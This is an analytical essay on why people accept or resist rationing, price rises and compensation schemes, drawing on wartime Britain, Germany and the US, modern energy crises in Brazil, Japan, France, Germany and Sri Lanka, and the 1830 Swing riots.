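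The milk and orange schemes both favoured particular groups. About a third of the housewives gave the needs of children and invalids as their reason for approving of the milk scheme. Most critics of the orange scheme said that other people should have a share too. Even among housewives with children under five, who stood to gain, 24 per cent disapproved. Overall opposition to the orange scheme had fallen by about ten percentage points since December 1941, but approval had hardly changed because people had become doubtful instead. *Attitudes to Rationing* points out that the orange scheme was the only one without watertight rules. People may accept unequal shares if the need is obvious and the rules are clear, though two schemes are too few to settle it.

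Under rationing, the rich could still buy expensive unrationed food and eat in restaurants without giving up coupons. In early 1943 the Wartime Social Survey asked 2,671 people whether rationing should be stricter in any way, and 21.4 per cent said yes. One of the more frequent suggestions was to stop the rich from buying food that the poor could not afford.

### The black market and its limits

Many people who approved of rationing still broke its rules. Spartacus Educational, a teaching website, reports 2,141 prosecutions and 1,994 convictions under the food rationing system in March 1941. Court figures miss most petty offences and rise when inspectors work harder. Officials suspected that 90 per cent of people who claimed to have lost their ration books were lying, but usually issued new ones because they could not prove it (Singleton 2000, reviewing Ina Zweiniger-Bargielowska's *Austerity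 in Britain*).

Clothing coupons had the largest black market. Working-class women with large families sold coupons they could not afford to use. The jazz trumpeter John Basnett recalled buying them in pubs for sixpence or a shilling each and selling them in richer districts for three shillings or more. Trading coupons was banned, but richer buyers still got extra clothes and poorer women still sold their coupons. The ban made both groups offenders and left most of the money with Basnett.

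Roodhouse nevertheless argues that the black market stayed much smaller than it could have been. His best evidence is that many coupons went unused throughout the period. If everyone who wanted more had been willing to buy illegally, traders would have bought up those coupons. Some people may not have known where to find a buyer, but Roodhouse thinks many had the means and motive to cheat and chose not to.

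He doubts that patriotism or respect for the law can explain this. Support for rationing stayed high after the war ended, and people obeyed some regulations but not others. According to Bernard Porter's review of Roodhouse's book *Black Market Britain* in the London Review of Books, people judged some breaches more harshly than others. They saw little harm in swapping spare coupons or taking a bit of surplus coal, provided it did not hurt the war effort or their neighbours. They thought it much worse to make money from other people's shortages. The slogan "fair shares for all" limited cheating because few people would openly reject it. But it also gave them an excuse to cheat, since a man who thought his share was too small could tell himself that an extra chop only made things fair.

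The British government tried to show that the rules applied to the powerful. The courts sent the actor and composer Ivor Novello to prison over his petrol ration, and newspapers covered the case widely. Lady Astor, a Member of Parliament, also got into trouble for breaking the regulations. An American driver with an "X" sticker, which allowed unlimited fuel, could not have been prosecuted as Novello was. British officials were gentler with small offences, partly because they feared that they would lose public goodwill if they policed harshly.

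Equal rations did not guarantee equal shares at home. Housewives often gave some of their own food to husbands and children, and they also did most of the queuing and cooking. Yet in the 1942 survey only 11 per cent of women were dissatisfied, compared with 19 per cent of men. Singleton reports that men were more tolerant than women during the postwar years of austerity, perhaps because they could eat at work canteens.

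### Bread rationing after the war

In July 1946 the Labour government rationed bread, which Britain had never done during the war. Hansard's *House of Commons* (1946), the record of parliamentary debates, includes a petition from 4,152 people in and around the town of Ware. They said they had "cheerfully borne restrictions and rationing in time of war" and called bread rationing in peacetime unnecessary. Two weeks later, another MP presented a petition against it with 300,000 signatures (Hansard, 1946).

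Winston Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, attacked the plan on the same ground. In Hansard's *Bread Rationing Order* (1946) he argued that it would save at most 7 per cent of bread consumption, and that ministers had not shown why they needed so small a saving so urgently. John Strachey, the Minister of Food, accepted Churchill's arithmetic but replied that Canada's grain stores were completely empty. The Spectator (1946) agreed that the saving would be small but thought that even a small margin of safety was worth having. An empty grain store in Montreal was much harder for British housewives to see than a bombed street, and if rationing prevented a shortage, they would never see the shortage it had prevented.

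People still complied with bread rationing, even as their acceptance of it weakened. Ten days into the scheme, Strachey told Parliament that no bakers had been prosecuted, and he thanked shopkeepers and housewives for their cooperation (Hansard, 1946). He had an interest in saying so, and ten days is a short time. But flour deliveries per person in the year to June 1948 were 6 per cent lower than in the year before rationing began (Hansard, 1948). That is close to the saving the government had predicted, though other changes in diet may have contributed. Time magazine reported that housewives and bakers submitted, and that Labour won the July 1946 by-elections with narrower margins.

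Public support for peacetime rationing was already somewhat weak before the war ended. *Food Schemes (i)* reports that when the Wartime Social Survey asked 2,944 housewives in May and June 1942 which schemes they wanted to keep after the war, 82 per cent chose price control but only 48.7 per cent chose rationing. By November 1947, 41 per cent of people in Britain thought that better rations and food supplies were the government's most urgent task, according to a Gallup poll described in Papers Past's *Improved Rations*.

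*Rationing, austerity and the Conservative party recovery after 1945* (Zweiniger-Bargielowska, 1994) argues that the Conservatives deliberately built a coalition around this discontent with shortages and controls, which contributed to their victory in 1951. Other historians give more weight to Labour's exhaustion and the decline of the Liberals. Labour also won more votes than the Conservatives in 1951, though fewer seats, so many people were still willing to vote for the government that had kept rationing through six years of peace.

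Britain's officials, ration books and shops were much the same in 1946 as in 1944, so the design of rationing was evidently not enough to keep acceptance high. But the loss of the wartime threat was only one of the changes. The government cut some rations below wartime levels, and the end of the coalition gave the opposition a reason to campaign against them. Singleton questions whether such strict food rationing was necessary, since Britain was spending scarce dollars on tobacco and did not ration it. If people had the same doubt, they had stopped believing in the purpose of rationing as well as in the danger.

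### Germany and the United States

Germany's rationing system broke down in the First World War even though the country faced an obvious threat. The Allied blockade cut off imports of food and fertiliser, and the government began to ration bread in 1915. Officials later rationed most other staples but often could not supply the full ration. The potato harvest failed in 1916, and many city dwellers spent the following winter eating turnips. By the summer of 1917 the official ration provided about 1,000 calories a day, less than half of what most adults need.

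In Germany during the First World War, obeying the rationing rules meant going hungry. Historians estimate that by the end of the war between a third and a half of the country's eggs and meat passed through the black market, where richer people could outbid the rest. In April 1917 the government cut the bread ration, and about 200,000 workers in Berlin went on strike. Belinda Davis's *Home Fires Burning* (2000) describes how poorer women in Berlin's food queues at first demanded more state control, because they wanted officials to make farmers and shopkeepers share. When officials failed to do so, many of the women lost faith that the government could provide equal shares and turned against it.

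Badly designed price controls contributed to the German shortage. The government capped the prices of some foods before others, so farmers had reason to feed cheap grain and potatoes to pigs or to switch to products without a price limit. More consistent controls would have helped, but they could not have replaced the missing imports. In the Second World War, Britain kept its sea routes open and received large amounts of American food, so it could leave bread unrationed, which no German government could have done in 1917.

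The United States had plenty of food and faced much less danger at home. Hugh Rockoff, an American economic historian, examines its wartime controls in *Drastic Measures* (1984). The Office of Price Administration froze most prices in the spring of 1942 and rationed goods such as sugar, meat and petrol through thousands of local boards staffed largely by volunteers. Prices still rose considerably under the first freeze, so Roosevelt tightened it in April 1943. Consumer prices then rose by only about 2 per cent a year until the end of the war. Congress let the controls lapse in the summer of 1946, and prices rose by roughly 15 per cent in six months.

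The official figures make the controls look more effective than they were. A butcher could keep to the legal price but put more fat in the mince, or make customers buy something else with their steak. Some of the jump in official prices in 1946 therefore probably reflected earlier increases that had been hidden. Rockoff concludes that evasion was substantial, especially for meat, but that the controls still held back inflation for the few years they were needed.

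Evasion seems to have been worse in America than in Britain. Porter attributes this partly to the war's smaller effect on daily life in America. According to Singleton, Zweiniger-Bargielowska points to tighter British administration and to America's tradition of organised crime, which dominated its black market. Nobody has comparable measurements of evasion in the two countries, so it is hard to say how much each factor mattered.

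Being able to deliver the ration looks like the most basic requirement, since neither an obvious threat nor a rule of equal shares could save a system that left people hungry. Where governments could deliver, people mostly complied even when the threat was distant, as in America, or gone, as in Britain after 1945. The threat seems to have affected how willingly people complied more than whether they did. Equal shares probably also made people more willing and limited cheating, but none of these countries tried a plainly unequal ration with good supplies, so these cases can't show how much fairness contributed.

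### Taxing the rich as compensation

Flat rations did nothing about the war's most unequal burden, military service. Young men risked their lives while some factory owners made large profits, and no government can divide military service equally between a 20-year-old soldier and a 70-year-old investor. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that democracies responded by taxing wealthy people heavily. In their account, people support such taxes most when they believe the state has favoured the rich in some other way, as mass conscription did by taking ordinary men's labour while leaving capital alone. They call this the compensatory argument. The more familiar argument, that the rich should pay more because they can afford to, applies equally in peacetime and in war.

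Scheve and Stasavage's main evidence is the history of top tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918, and the French rate rose from 2 per cent in 1915 to 50 per cent in 1920. Countries that stayed out of the First World War, such as the Netherlands and Sweden, raised their top rates by much less. Taxes on large inheritances followed a similar pattern. Scheve and Stasavage also found that British politicians debating taxes appealed mainly to ability to pay before the war, but argued much more often during it that wealth should be conscripted along with men. Canada introduced its first federal income tax in 1917, the same year as the conscription law that divided English and French speakers.

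The main objection is that governments taxed the rich more because they needed the money. A country at war may have to spend several times its normal budget, and once ordinary taxpayers are paying more, taxing the rich is an obvious way to raise the rest. Mass armies are expensive, so the need for revenue and the demand for compensation appeared together. The American timetable fits both explanations. Congress began the draft in May 1917 and raised the top income tax rate from 15 to 67 per cent in October, when it had both conscripts to compensate and an army to pay for.

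Scheve and Stasavage reply that a need for money explains why taxes rose but not why so much of the increase fell on the rich. The debates support them, because politicians presumably chose arguments they expected voters to find convincing. But a minister desperate for revenue might have used the same arguments to justify a tax he would have imposed anyway. A conservative parliament set France's 50 per cent rate, so left-wing governments alone are unlikely to explain the pattern. However, that parliament also had enormous war debts.

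Tax rates show what legislatures passed, and the debates show how politicians defended it, but neither shows whether conscripts served more willingly because the rich were paying tax at 77 per cent. The theory explains why heavy taxes on wealth became acceptable after governments had demanded military service. Levi's idea of contingent consent suggests that the taxes could in turn have made service more acceptable, by showing that the rich were doing their share, but testing that would require evidence about the soldiers.

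## Quotas, prices and appeals in energy shortages

British officials rationed petrol in 1939 after rejecting a higher tax as slow and unfair. Governments that run short of energy in peacetime can also limit what each household uses, or they can let the price rise, raise the price and return the money, ask people to save energy, or subsidise it so people can keep buying it.

| Measure | Who bears the cost | What people can see |
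|---|---|---|
| Quota | Everyone who has to cut back, rich or poor | Their own limit, and that others have one too |
| Higher price | Everyone who buys energy, with poorer people giving up the most | The price, but not where the money goes |
| Higher price with a rebate | Mainly heavy users, while light users may gain | The price at every purchase, and the rebate now and then |
| Public appeal | People who choose to save | Little of what others are doing, unless someone publishes it |
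| Subsidy or tax cut | Taxpayers, often years later | The lower price, but not the bill for it |

A quota and a higher price can save the same amount of fuel but affect people very differently. Suppose a town has to cut its petrol use from 1,000 litres a day to 800. If a quota limits each driver to 80 per cent of her previous use, everyone gives up a fifth. If the price rises until sales fall to 800 litres, a surgeon may drive as much as ever while a cleaner gives up half her trips. An advantage of the higher price is that no official has to decide whose trip is urgent, but buyers may suspect the sellers of profiteering, as many Americans did in the 1970s.

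A fuel subsidy gives people less reason to cut back, so if fuel is physically short, some of them will be unable to buy any.

### Brazil's electricity quotas

Brazil got nearly nine-tenths of its electricity from hydroelectric dams in 2001. *What Changes Energy Consumption, and for How Long?* (Gerard, 2013) reports that reservoirs ran down in much of the country after poor rains and years of low investment, and that supply fell short by more than 20 per cent. From June 2001 until the end of February 2002, the government gave each household a monthly target for electricity use instead of cutting off whole districts in turn.

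The usual target was 80 per cent of what the household had used in the same season a year earlier. A family that had used 300 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month could now use 240. Families that used less than 100 kWh, most of them poor, did not have to cut back, and they earned a bonus if they did. Larger users who exceeded their targets paid a surcharge, and the electricity company could disconnect them for several days. The government also campaigned for everyone to save electricity.

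The economists Francisco Costa and François Gerard estimate that the programme reduced residential electricity use by 23 per cent. Gerard's earlier estimate was 25 per cent per customer. Both exceed the 20 per cent cut that the targets required, even though the smallest users were exempt, so many households must have saved more than they had to.

The estimates come from a comparison with southern Brazil, where the reservoirs were full and the government set no targets. This removes the effect of anything that changed across the whole country, such as the economy. But southerners saw the same news and heard the same appeals. If they also saved some electricity, the comparison understates how much Brazilians saved in response to the crisis.

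About half of the reduction lasted for at least 12 years after the quotas ended. A household that would otherwise have used 200 kWh a month used about 154 during the rationing and about 177 long afterwards. People may have formed new habits, or replaced old appliances and found no reason to go back. Either way, doing without some of that electricity was evidently easier than it had seemed.

The targets were less equal than British food rations. A family that had always been careful had to cut its already low use, and was left with a smaller allowance than a family that had run three air conditioners. But targets based on past use take some account of needs that officials cannot see, such as a sick relative or a badly built house. The exemption for small users also removed the most obvious injustice.

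Officials also had to divide the burden between homes and workplaces. In one economic model of the rationing, a 10 per cent cut in power would lower national output by about 3 per cent if half the saving came from homes and other non-productive uses, but by about 6 per cent if only a quarter did. Asking more of households therefore protected jobs, though few people could have seen this from their electricity bills.

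Nobody knows how much each part of the programme contributed, because the targets, bonuses, penalties and appeals all began together. Compliance was high, but Brazilians may still have blamed the government for the shortage. Its approval ratings fell when the crisis began, and its candidate lost the 2002 presidential election, although voters had other grievances by then.

### Orders and appeals in Japan

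Japan faced a sudden electricity shortage after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, which wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and put other power stations out of action. During March, the Tokyo Electric Power Company cut off power to parts of its region in turn. To avoid more blackouts in the summer, when air conditioning pushes up demand, the government had to reduce the peak, the most power people use at any one moment.

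The government ordered large electricity users in the Tokyo and Tohoku regions to keep their weekday peak use 15 per cent below the previous summer's. A firm that deliberately broke the limit risked a fine of up to 1 million yen. The government asked households and small firms to meet the same target voluntarily.

Peak demand in the Tokyo region fell 18 per cent, from about 60 gigawatts in 2010 to 49 in 2011, and the region got through the summer without more planned blackouts. The government estimated that large users cut their peak by more than a quarter and households by roughly a tenth or less.

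The two groups had very different options, so their results are not a fair test of orders against appeals. A factory could run its own generator or move work to a time when demand was lower. Carmakers closed on Thursdays and Fridays and worked at weekends instead, which lowered the weekday peak but left some parents looking for childcare on Sundays. Many firms were also producing less because the earthquake had damaged their suppliers. A family on a hot afternoon could do little except turn off the lights and put up with a warmer room. The summer was also somewhat cooler than the one before, which accounts for some of the fall in demand.

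Japanese people could see the danger and their progress against it unusually well. They had just lived through blackouts, and television programmes and screens in railway stations showed how close demand was to the limit of supply. Those figures also reassured people who were saving electricity that millions of others were too, which an appeal alone cannot do.

A later experiment tested appeals and prices separately. Ito, Ida and Tanaka randomly divided 691 households near Kyoto into three groups (*Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, 2018). On high-demand days in the summer of 2012, one group received only a message asking it to save electricity in the afternoon. Another paid about two and a half to four times the usual price during those hours. The third group received neither.

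The message reduced electricity use by about 8 per cent at first, but the effect soon faded as the researchers repeated the message. The effect returned after a long break. The higher prices cut electricity use by 14 to 17 per cent, and this effect lasted when the researchers repeated them. Households in the price group kept using less electricity after the experiment ended.

The participants had volunteered, so they may have been more willing than most people to respond to either method. They also faced only a few hours of high prices at a time. Still, the results suggest that a government can rely on an appeal to get through a few critical days, but will probably need something else if the shortage lasts for months.

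### France's fuel tax and the yellow vests

Higher prices worked well in Kyoto, where people had agreed to take part, but France imposed them on the whole country. Its carbon tax charged for fuel according to how much carbon dioxide the fuel releases. In January 2018 the government raised taxes by almost 8 cents a litre on diesel and 4 cents on petrol, and it planned further increases every year until 2022.

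On 17 November 2018 nearly 290,000 people in France blocked roads and roundabouts, wearing the yellow safety vests that drivers there have to carry. The protests continued for months, and some turned violent. In December the government cancelled the next carbon tax increase, and as Douenne and Fabre recount, it abandoned its plan for an ambitious rise in the tax.

Drivers could see what they were paying each time they filled up, but they couldn't trace how most of the money was spent because it went into the general budget. World oil prices had also risen in 2018, so the pump price rose by much more than the tax. Earlier that year the government had replaced the wealth tax with a narrower one on property, which let protesters say that commuters were paying for a gift to the rich. That complaint is close to the compensatory argument Scheve and Stasavage found in wartime debates, except that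 the tax system was now the source of the unfairness instead of the remedy.

Economists' standard answer to the problem is to collect the tax and pay all of it back in equal amounts. Rich people generally buy more energy than poor people, so most poor households receive more than they pay. For *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022), Douenne and Fabre surveyed about 3,000 French people on this idea in early 2019, while the protests were still going on. The tax they described would add about 11 cents to a litre of petrol and raise heating costs, and every adult would receive €110 a year.

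A couple who buy 1,000 litres of petrol a year and do not heat their home with gas or oil would pay an extra €110 in tax and receive €220, leaving them €110 better off. They would lose money only if they bought more than 2,000 litres a year. But they would see an extra €5.50 every time they bought 50 litres, while the payment would arrive separately, perhaps months later.

According to Douenne, the scheme would have left 70 per cent of households better off, but only 10 per cent of people supported it. The vast majority expected to lose money. Respondents also wrongly thought that it would hurt the poor more than the rich, and doubted that it would help the environment.

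Some of this pessimism is understandable. Whether a household gains or loses depends on where it lives and how it heats its home as well as on its income, so even a scheme that helps most poor people leaves some of them worse off. A nurse who drives 60 kilometres to work knows what she spends on petrol, but she cannot easily check a claim about the average household. She also has to trust future governments to keep sending the money.

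To test whether the beliefs caused the opposition, the researchers gave information about the scheme to randomly chosen respondents and compared them with the rest. Douenne and Fabre calculate in their working paper *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (2020) that correcting all three mistaken beliefs would produce a majority in favour.

But the information convinced only a small minority. People who opposed the tax tended to dismiss good news about it, and respondents revised their views more readily when the news was bad. Douenne and Fabre conclude that pessimism leads people to reject the tax, and that rejecting it also makes them more pessimistic. The calculated majority shows how much the beliefs matter, but a government could not expect to win it just by giving people information.

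France never introduced the rebate, and the survey took place at a time of unusual anger, so people might have changed their minds if the money had arrived. Canada's experience gives little reason to expect that. From 2019 its federal government returned most of the revenue from a fuel charge to households. *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) found that many Canadians underestimated what they received, and that telling them the true amount did little to raise support. Canada abolished the charge on consumers in 2025.

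### Germany's gas price brake

In Germany, the price of gas rose in 2022 without any new tax, because Russia cut its deliveries to Europe after invading Ukraine. The government wanted to protect households from bills they could not pay, but it also needed them to use less gas, because supplies might not have lasted the winter. A simple price cap would have helped with the bills but removed much of the reason to save gas.

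The gas price brake, which applied throughout 2023, tried to do both. The government subsidised 80 per cent of each household's past use, so that households in effect paid 12 cents per kWh for that amount. The subsidy did not depend on how much gas they used that year.

Suppose a household used 20,000 kWh a year in the past and now faces a market price of 20 cents. The subsidy covers the 8-cent difference between 20 and 12 cents on 80 per cent of past use:

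subsidy = 0.8 × 20,000 kWh × €0.08 = €1,280

The household receives €1,280 whatever it does next. The table below compares its yearly bill under the brake with its bill under a plain cap of 12 cents.

| Gas used this year | Bill at the market price | Bill with the brake | Bill with a 12-cent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 kWh | €3,200 | €1,920 | €1,920 |
| 20,000 kWh | €4,000 | €2,720 | €2,400 |
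| 24,000 kWh | €4,800 | €3,520 | €2,880 |

If the household cuts its use from 20,000 to 16,000 kWh, it saves €800 under the brake, or 20 cents per kWh, but only €480 under the cap. The brake therefore keeps the incentive to save as strong as it would be at the full market price, while cutting the bill by almost a third for a household that doesn't reduce its use.

A weakness of Germany's design was that the subsidy rose with past use. At the same price, a villa that had used 40,000 kWh would receive €2,560, compared with €512 for a flat that had used 8,000 kWh. Equal payments, though fairer in appearance, would have left some poor families in badly insulated houses with bills they could not afford. Brazil also let heavy users keep larger allowances.

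The brake's other weakness was that people could easily misunderstand it. Its incentive to save energy worked only if households knew the price of their next kWh. The description "80 per cent at 12 cents" made the brake sound generous, but a household that heard it might think that price was 12 cents rather than 20, and so save less.

Germans saved a great deal of gas. *Natural gas savings in Germany during the 2022 energy crisis* (Ruhnau, Stiewe and colleagues, 2023) estimates that gas use in the second half of 2022 was 23 per cent lower than it would have been at the same temperatures without the crisis. Figures from the federal network regulator, which do not adjust for the weather, put total use in 2023 about 17 per cent below the average for 2018 to 2021.

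The savings of 2022 came before the brake started, so it cannot explain them. Prices cannot easily explain all of them either. Industry began to cut back in September 2021, when wholesale prices were already rising, but households and small firms saved substantially only from March 2022, just after the invasion. Many had contracts that kept their prices low for months longer. Some may have been preparing for higher bills, and others may have wanted to keep money from Russia or feared that gas would run out. The fall in energy use does not show which motive mattered most.

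In the summer of 2022, European Union governments agreed on a voluntary target of cutting gas use by 15 per cent, which ministers had the power to make binding. Between August 2022 and March 2023, the Union used about 18 per cent less gas than its average over the previous five years. That was a large cut for a voluntary scheme, though the mild winter helped, and part of the saving came from fertiliser and chemical plants that shut down because gas had become too expensive. These shutdowns placed a heavier burden on the plants' workers than turning down the thermostat placed on households.

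### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026), oil shipments through the strait fell from about 20 million barrels a day to almost nothing, the largest supply disruption in the oil market's history. IEA members must keep plans ready to reduce demand in such an emergency.

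The shortage came and went over the following months. In June, an agreement between the United States and Iran let tankers through the strait again (World Oil, *Hormuz reopening gains momentum as tankers resume transit*, 2026). New attacks followed in July, and in August Iran was still drawing up its conditions for reopening the strait, according to *Oil prices fall after Iran steps up truce efforts* (Al-Monitor, 2026). By late September, oil shipments were only about a million barrels a day below their pre-war level, according to *Hormuz Oil Flows Are Near Prewar Levels* (International Business Times, 2026).

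Schuler (2026), in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, put ship traffic in mid-November about 65 per cent below normal. This figure counts ships of all kinds, while the oil export figure counts barrels, which helps explain the difference between them. Oman Observer's *Oil's Iran war recovery masks a diesel shortage* (2026) reports that diesel was still scarce later that month, although crude oil was plentiful again.

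Most governments tried to shield people from the higher price. *Iran war analysis* (Gabbatiss, 2026) counted 185 measures in 60 countries by early April. At least 28 countries had cut fuel taxes and another 17 had capped fuel prices, while only 23 measures limited transport. The IEA (2026) later listed 109 countries that had taken some kind of action. Ministers presumably expected voters to like cheaper fuel, which drivers notice the same day, and to think less about the cost to the budget.

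Cheaper fuel in one country can worsen the shortage there. Spain cut value-added tax on fuel from 21 to 10 per cent in March, and drivers crossed the border from France and Portugal to fill up, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global 'fuel pandemic' deepens as Strait of Hormuz remains closed*. Slovenia limited private drivers to 50 litres at around the same time. DW's *How countries are tackling the global energy crisis* (2026) describes this as a weekly limit, but other reports describe it as daily. Few people need 50 litres a day, so a daily limit would mainly stop hoarding. The reports on Slovenia cover the announcement but not how drivers responded.

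The Atlantic Council's *The Strait of Hormuz closure forces a choice* (2026) argues that governments should have started rationing early. It says that governments using subsidies and price caps are betting that the war will end soon, and that these measures will make the later shortage worse if it does not. It also suggests that people may see rationing as fairer than high prices. This fits the British surveys from 1942, but the article gives no new evidence that people in 2026 felt the same way.

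### Sri Lanka's ration after eight months

Sri Lanka tried almost every available measure at once to manage its fuel shortage. Before rationing began on 15 March, drivers who feared a shortage helped cause one. They bought one and a half times the normal amount of fuel in the first ten days of the month, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lanka has '25 days of fuel left'*. The head of the state oil company said stocks meant to last until mid-month had already run out (Newsfirst, 2026). Drivers had good reason to fill up if they expected everyone else to. Rationing can prevent this by promising them a share later, if they believe the promise.

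The promise was hard to keep at first. *Private Fuel Firms Under Scrutiny Over Gaps* (Newsfirst, 2026) reports that three days into the scheme, drivers whose QR codes entitled them to petrol had waited since early morning at some private stations in Colombo for fuel that had not arrived. One driver said more than 100 three-wheeled taxis were in the queue.

By early April the government had also raised the fuel price by a third and given public officials Wednesdays off to save fuel, according to The Star's *Sri Lanka struggles to avert economic collapse over Middle East conflict* (2026). It then subsidised part of the cost, and in June the subsidy was 20 rupees a litre for petrol and 100 for diesel, according to Daily FT's *The price is wrong, twice* (2026). The state company charged 434 rupees for petrol and 407 for diesel, so the subsidy covered about 4 per cent of the full petrol price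 and 20 per cent of the diesel price. Favouring diesel helped bus passengers as well as car owners.

The ration was still in force in late August, more than five months after it began. According to Daily FT's *QR fuel distribution to continue* (2026), a government spokesman said diesel use had fallen by 10 per cent and petrol use by 9 per cent since the QR system started, and called the reduction relatively limited. The head of the state oil company had expected a 20 per cent reduction.

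The ration may not have caused even that smaller saving. If people buy 3 per cent less fuel for every 10 per cent rise in price, which is plausible over a few months, the price increase alone would account for most or all of it. The spokesman did not say which period the figures used for comparison. If it included the panic buying of early March, the real saving was smaller still. The ration may have done more to spread the fuel around, which was one of its original aims, than to reduce the total used.

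Queues returned in November. The state oil company said the country had enough fuel and blamed private distributors, which had cut deliveries because they were losing money. It identified 52 places where long queues had formed because no state filling station was nearby, as Daily FT reported in *CPC rules out fuel shortage* (2026). The companies agreed to supply those places first.

A minister had earlier warned of this kind of trouble. Defending the fifth price rise since February, he said that selling fuel below cost for long could make the market collapse, according to Daily FT's *Fuel price hike essential to prevent supply disruption, market collapse*. By September, however, the president had reportedly asked the International Monetary Fund for permission to subsidise fuel more heavily, according to *From queues to competition* (2026), a Daily FT column critical of the request. If prices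 were too low to cover the distributors' costs, the hours drivers spent waiting offset part of what they saved at the pump.

Sri Lankans also had a recent reason to take the danger seriously. In 2022 the country ran out of money for imports, drivers slept in their cars outside filling stations, and mass protests drove the president from office. People who remember that may tolerate rationing that others would not, so Sri Lanka's experience is an uncertain guide to countries that have had no such crisis recently.

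### Shorter weeks, higher prices and protest

Pakistan ordered a four-day week for government employees, closed schools and lowered the speed limit on highways. *Accelerating the Transition Away from Fossil Fuels* (Borrero, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Philippines also shortened the working week to four days. These measures are easy to see and hard to evade, because a closed office is closed to everyone. But the published accounts describe what the governments announced and don't measure how much fuel it saved. An official who drives to see relatives on her extra day off may use more petrol than she would have used commuting.

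Australia relied on an appeal at first. Its energy minister told drivers they did not need to panic buy, while announcing that 410 service stations had run out of diesel and 193 had no petrol, according to Sky News' *Iran war* (2026). Drivers could reasonably have taken those numbers as a reason to fill up sooner. Sky News does not report whether sales then rose or fell.

The shortage affected countries very unequally. American petrol use increased in the second quarter of 2026 even though pump prices in May were about 50 per cent above their pre-war level, according to AskFuzz (2026), a news aggregator that draws on the Associated Press and the IEA. But world oil use in May was 5.3 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, and Asia accounted for the largest share of the fall. Asia depends more on Middle Eastern oil, but Americans are also richer than most Asians and could more easily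 pay the higher price. If the figures are right, poorer countries probably made much of the cut in oil use, although nobody had decided that they should.

In June, a Reuters report carried by Hiru News (2026) described recent protests over energy prices and the cost of living in Kenya, Indonesia and Bolivia. A consultancy's index of global civil unrest had reached its highest level in six years. The index covers protests of every kind over the previous 12 months, so much of the unrest it recorded was unrelated to fuel.

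Arab News' *Hormuz crisis leaves poorer nations struggling with higher fuel bills* (2026) notes that people in the Middle East and parts of Africa have long regarded cheap fuel as part of what the state owes them, which makes taking it away more dangerous than never having offered it. Sudden price increases seem especially risky. In Kazakhstan in 2022, the government withdrew a subsidy and the price of the gas many drivers use doubled overnight, setting off protests across the country almost immediately. The Atlantic Council article recommends small, frequent increases for this reason.

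The protests of 2026 are weak evidence that people tolerate rations better than price rises. Far more governments let prices rise that year than imposed a strict ration, so protests about prices would have been more common even if people disliked both equally. Governments that rationed also tended to raise prices, as Sri Lanka did, so it is hard to separate their citizens' reactions to the two.

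## Compensation when an industry is closed or mechanised

Closing a mine or mechanising a port imposes large losses on a few thousand workers and the towns around them, and the lost jobs rarely come back. The millions of people affected by a fuel ration or a price rise usually lose less, and most can expect the measure to end. Closures and mechanisation usually happen more slowly than a lockdown or an oil shock, but they provide the best evidence on how people respond when a policy permanently takes away their livelihood. Governments and employers often offer compensation, and people then have to judge whether it is large enough and whether they will ever receive it.

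### Why a promise of compensation is hard to believe

Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* estimates that Chinese competition eliminated 1.5 to 2 million U.S. manufacturing jobs over seven years. These were a small share of all American jobs, but they were concentrated in towns that made the same goods as Chinese factories, while shoppers everywhere got benefits such as cheaper furniture and toys.

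In principle, a government can make such a change good for everyone by taxing the people who gain and compensating those who lose. The economist Nicholas Kaldor made this point about lower tariffs in 1939, as Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recounts. But the losers usually have to accept the change first and collect most of the money later.

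Suppose that closing a group of coal mines would benefit 10 million taxpayers by €10 each, or €100 million in all, and cost 1,000 miners €50,000 each, or €50 million in all. The government promises every miner €60,000. If it pays, each miner ends up €10,000 better off and the taxpayers still gain €40 million between them. The miners may nevertheless have good reason to refuse:

1. Before the closure, they can strike, block roads or campaign against the government, so ministers need their consent.
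2. Once they consent, the mines close and the tunnels flood. Some miners move away, and their union shrinks.
3. The payments fall due. They would cost taxpayers €60 million and gain them nothing further, because the mines have already closed. A new government may prefer to spend the money on something else.
4. The miners can foresee all of this before they consent.

If the miners think there is a 50 per cent chance that the government will pay, its promise is worth €30,000 to them, which is less than they would lose. They would have to be at least 83 per cent sure of payment to gain on average. The government could promise €100,000 instead, but paying that would use up the whole gain from the closure, and a later government would be even more tempted to break the promise. The two sides can therefore fail to reach a deal that would have left both better off.

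Economists call this a commitment problem. A government can reduce it by paying early, or by putting the money in a fund that later ministers cannot easily spend on other things. It can also close the mines in stages, so that the remaining miners can still strike if it stops paying. A union that expects to survive the closure also helps, because it can punish a broken promise years later. But the example assumes that miners care only about money.

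### Threshing machines in the 1830s

In 1830, English farm labourers had no promise of compensation for the work they were losing to machines. Many of them spent the winter threshing, or beating the grain out of harvested crops by hand, which provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. From August 1830, labourers and village craftsmen burned barns, attacked officials and broke machines in what became known as the Captain Swing riots. By the end of the year, they had attacked 514 threshing machines. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

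In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines caused the unrest. They searched old newspapers and farm surveys for mentions of threshing machines in 9,674 parishes and compared the results with records of the riots. The chance of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent in the others.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes with different soils. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to the risk of unrest. They also had far fewer riots in 1830–32, although soil had made no clear difference to unrest in earlier decades.

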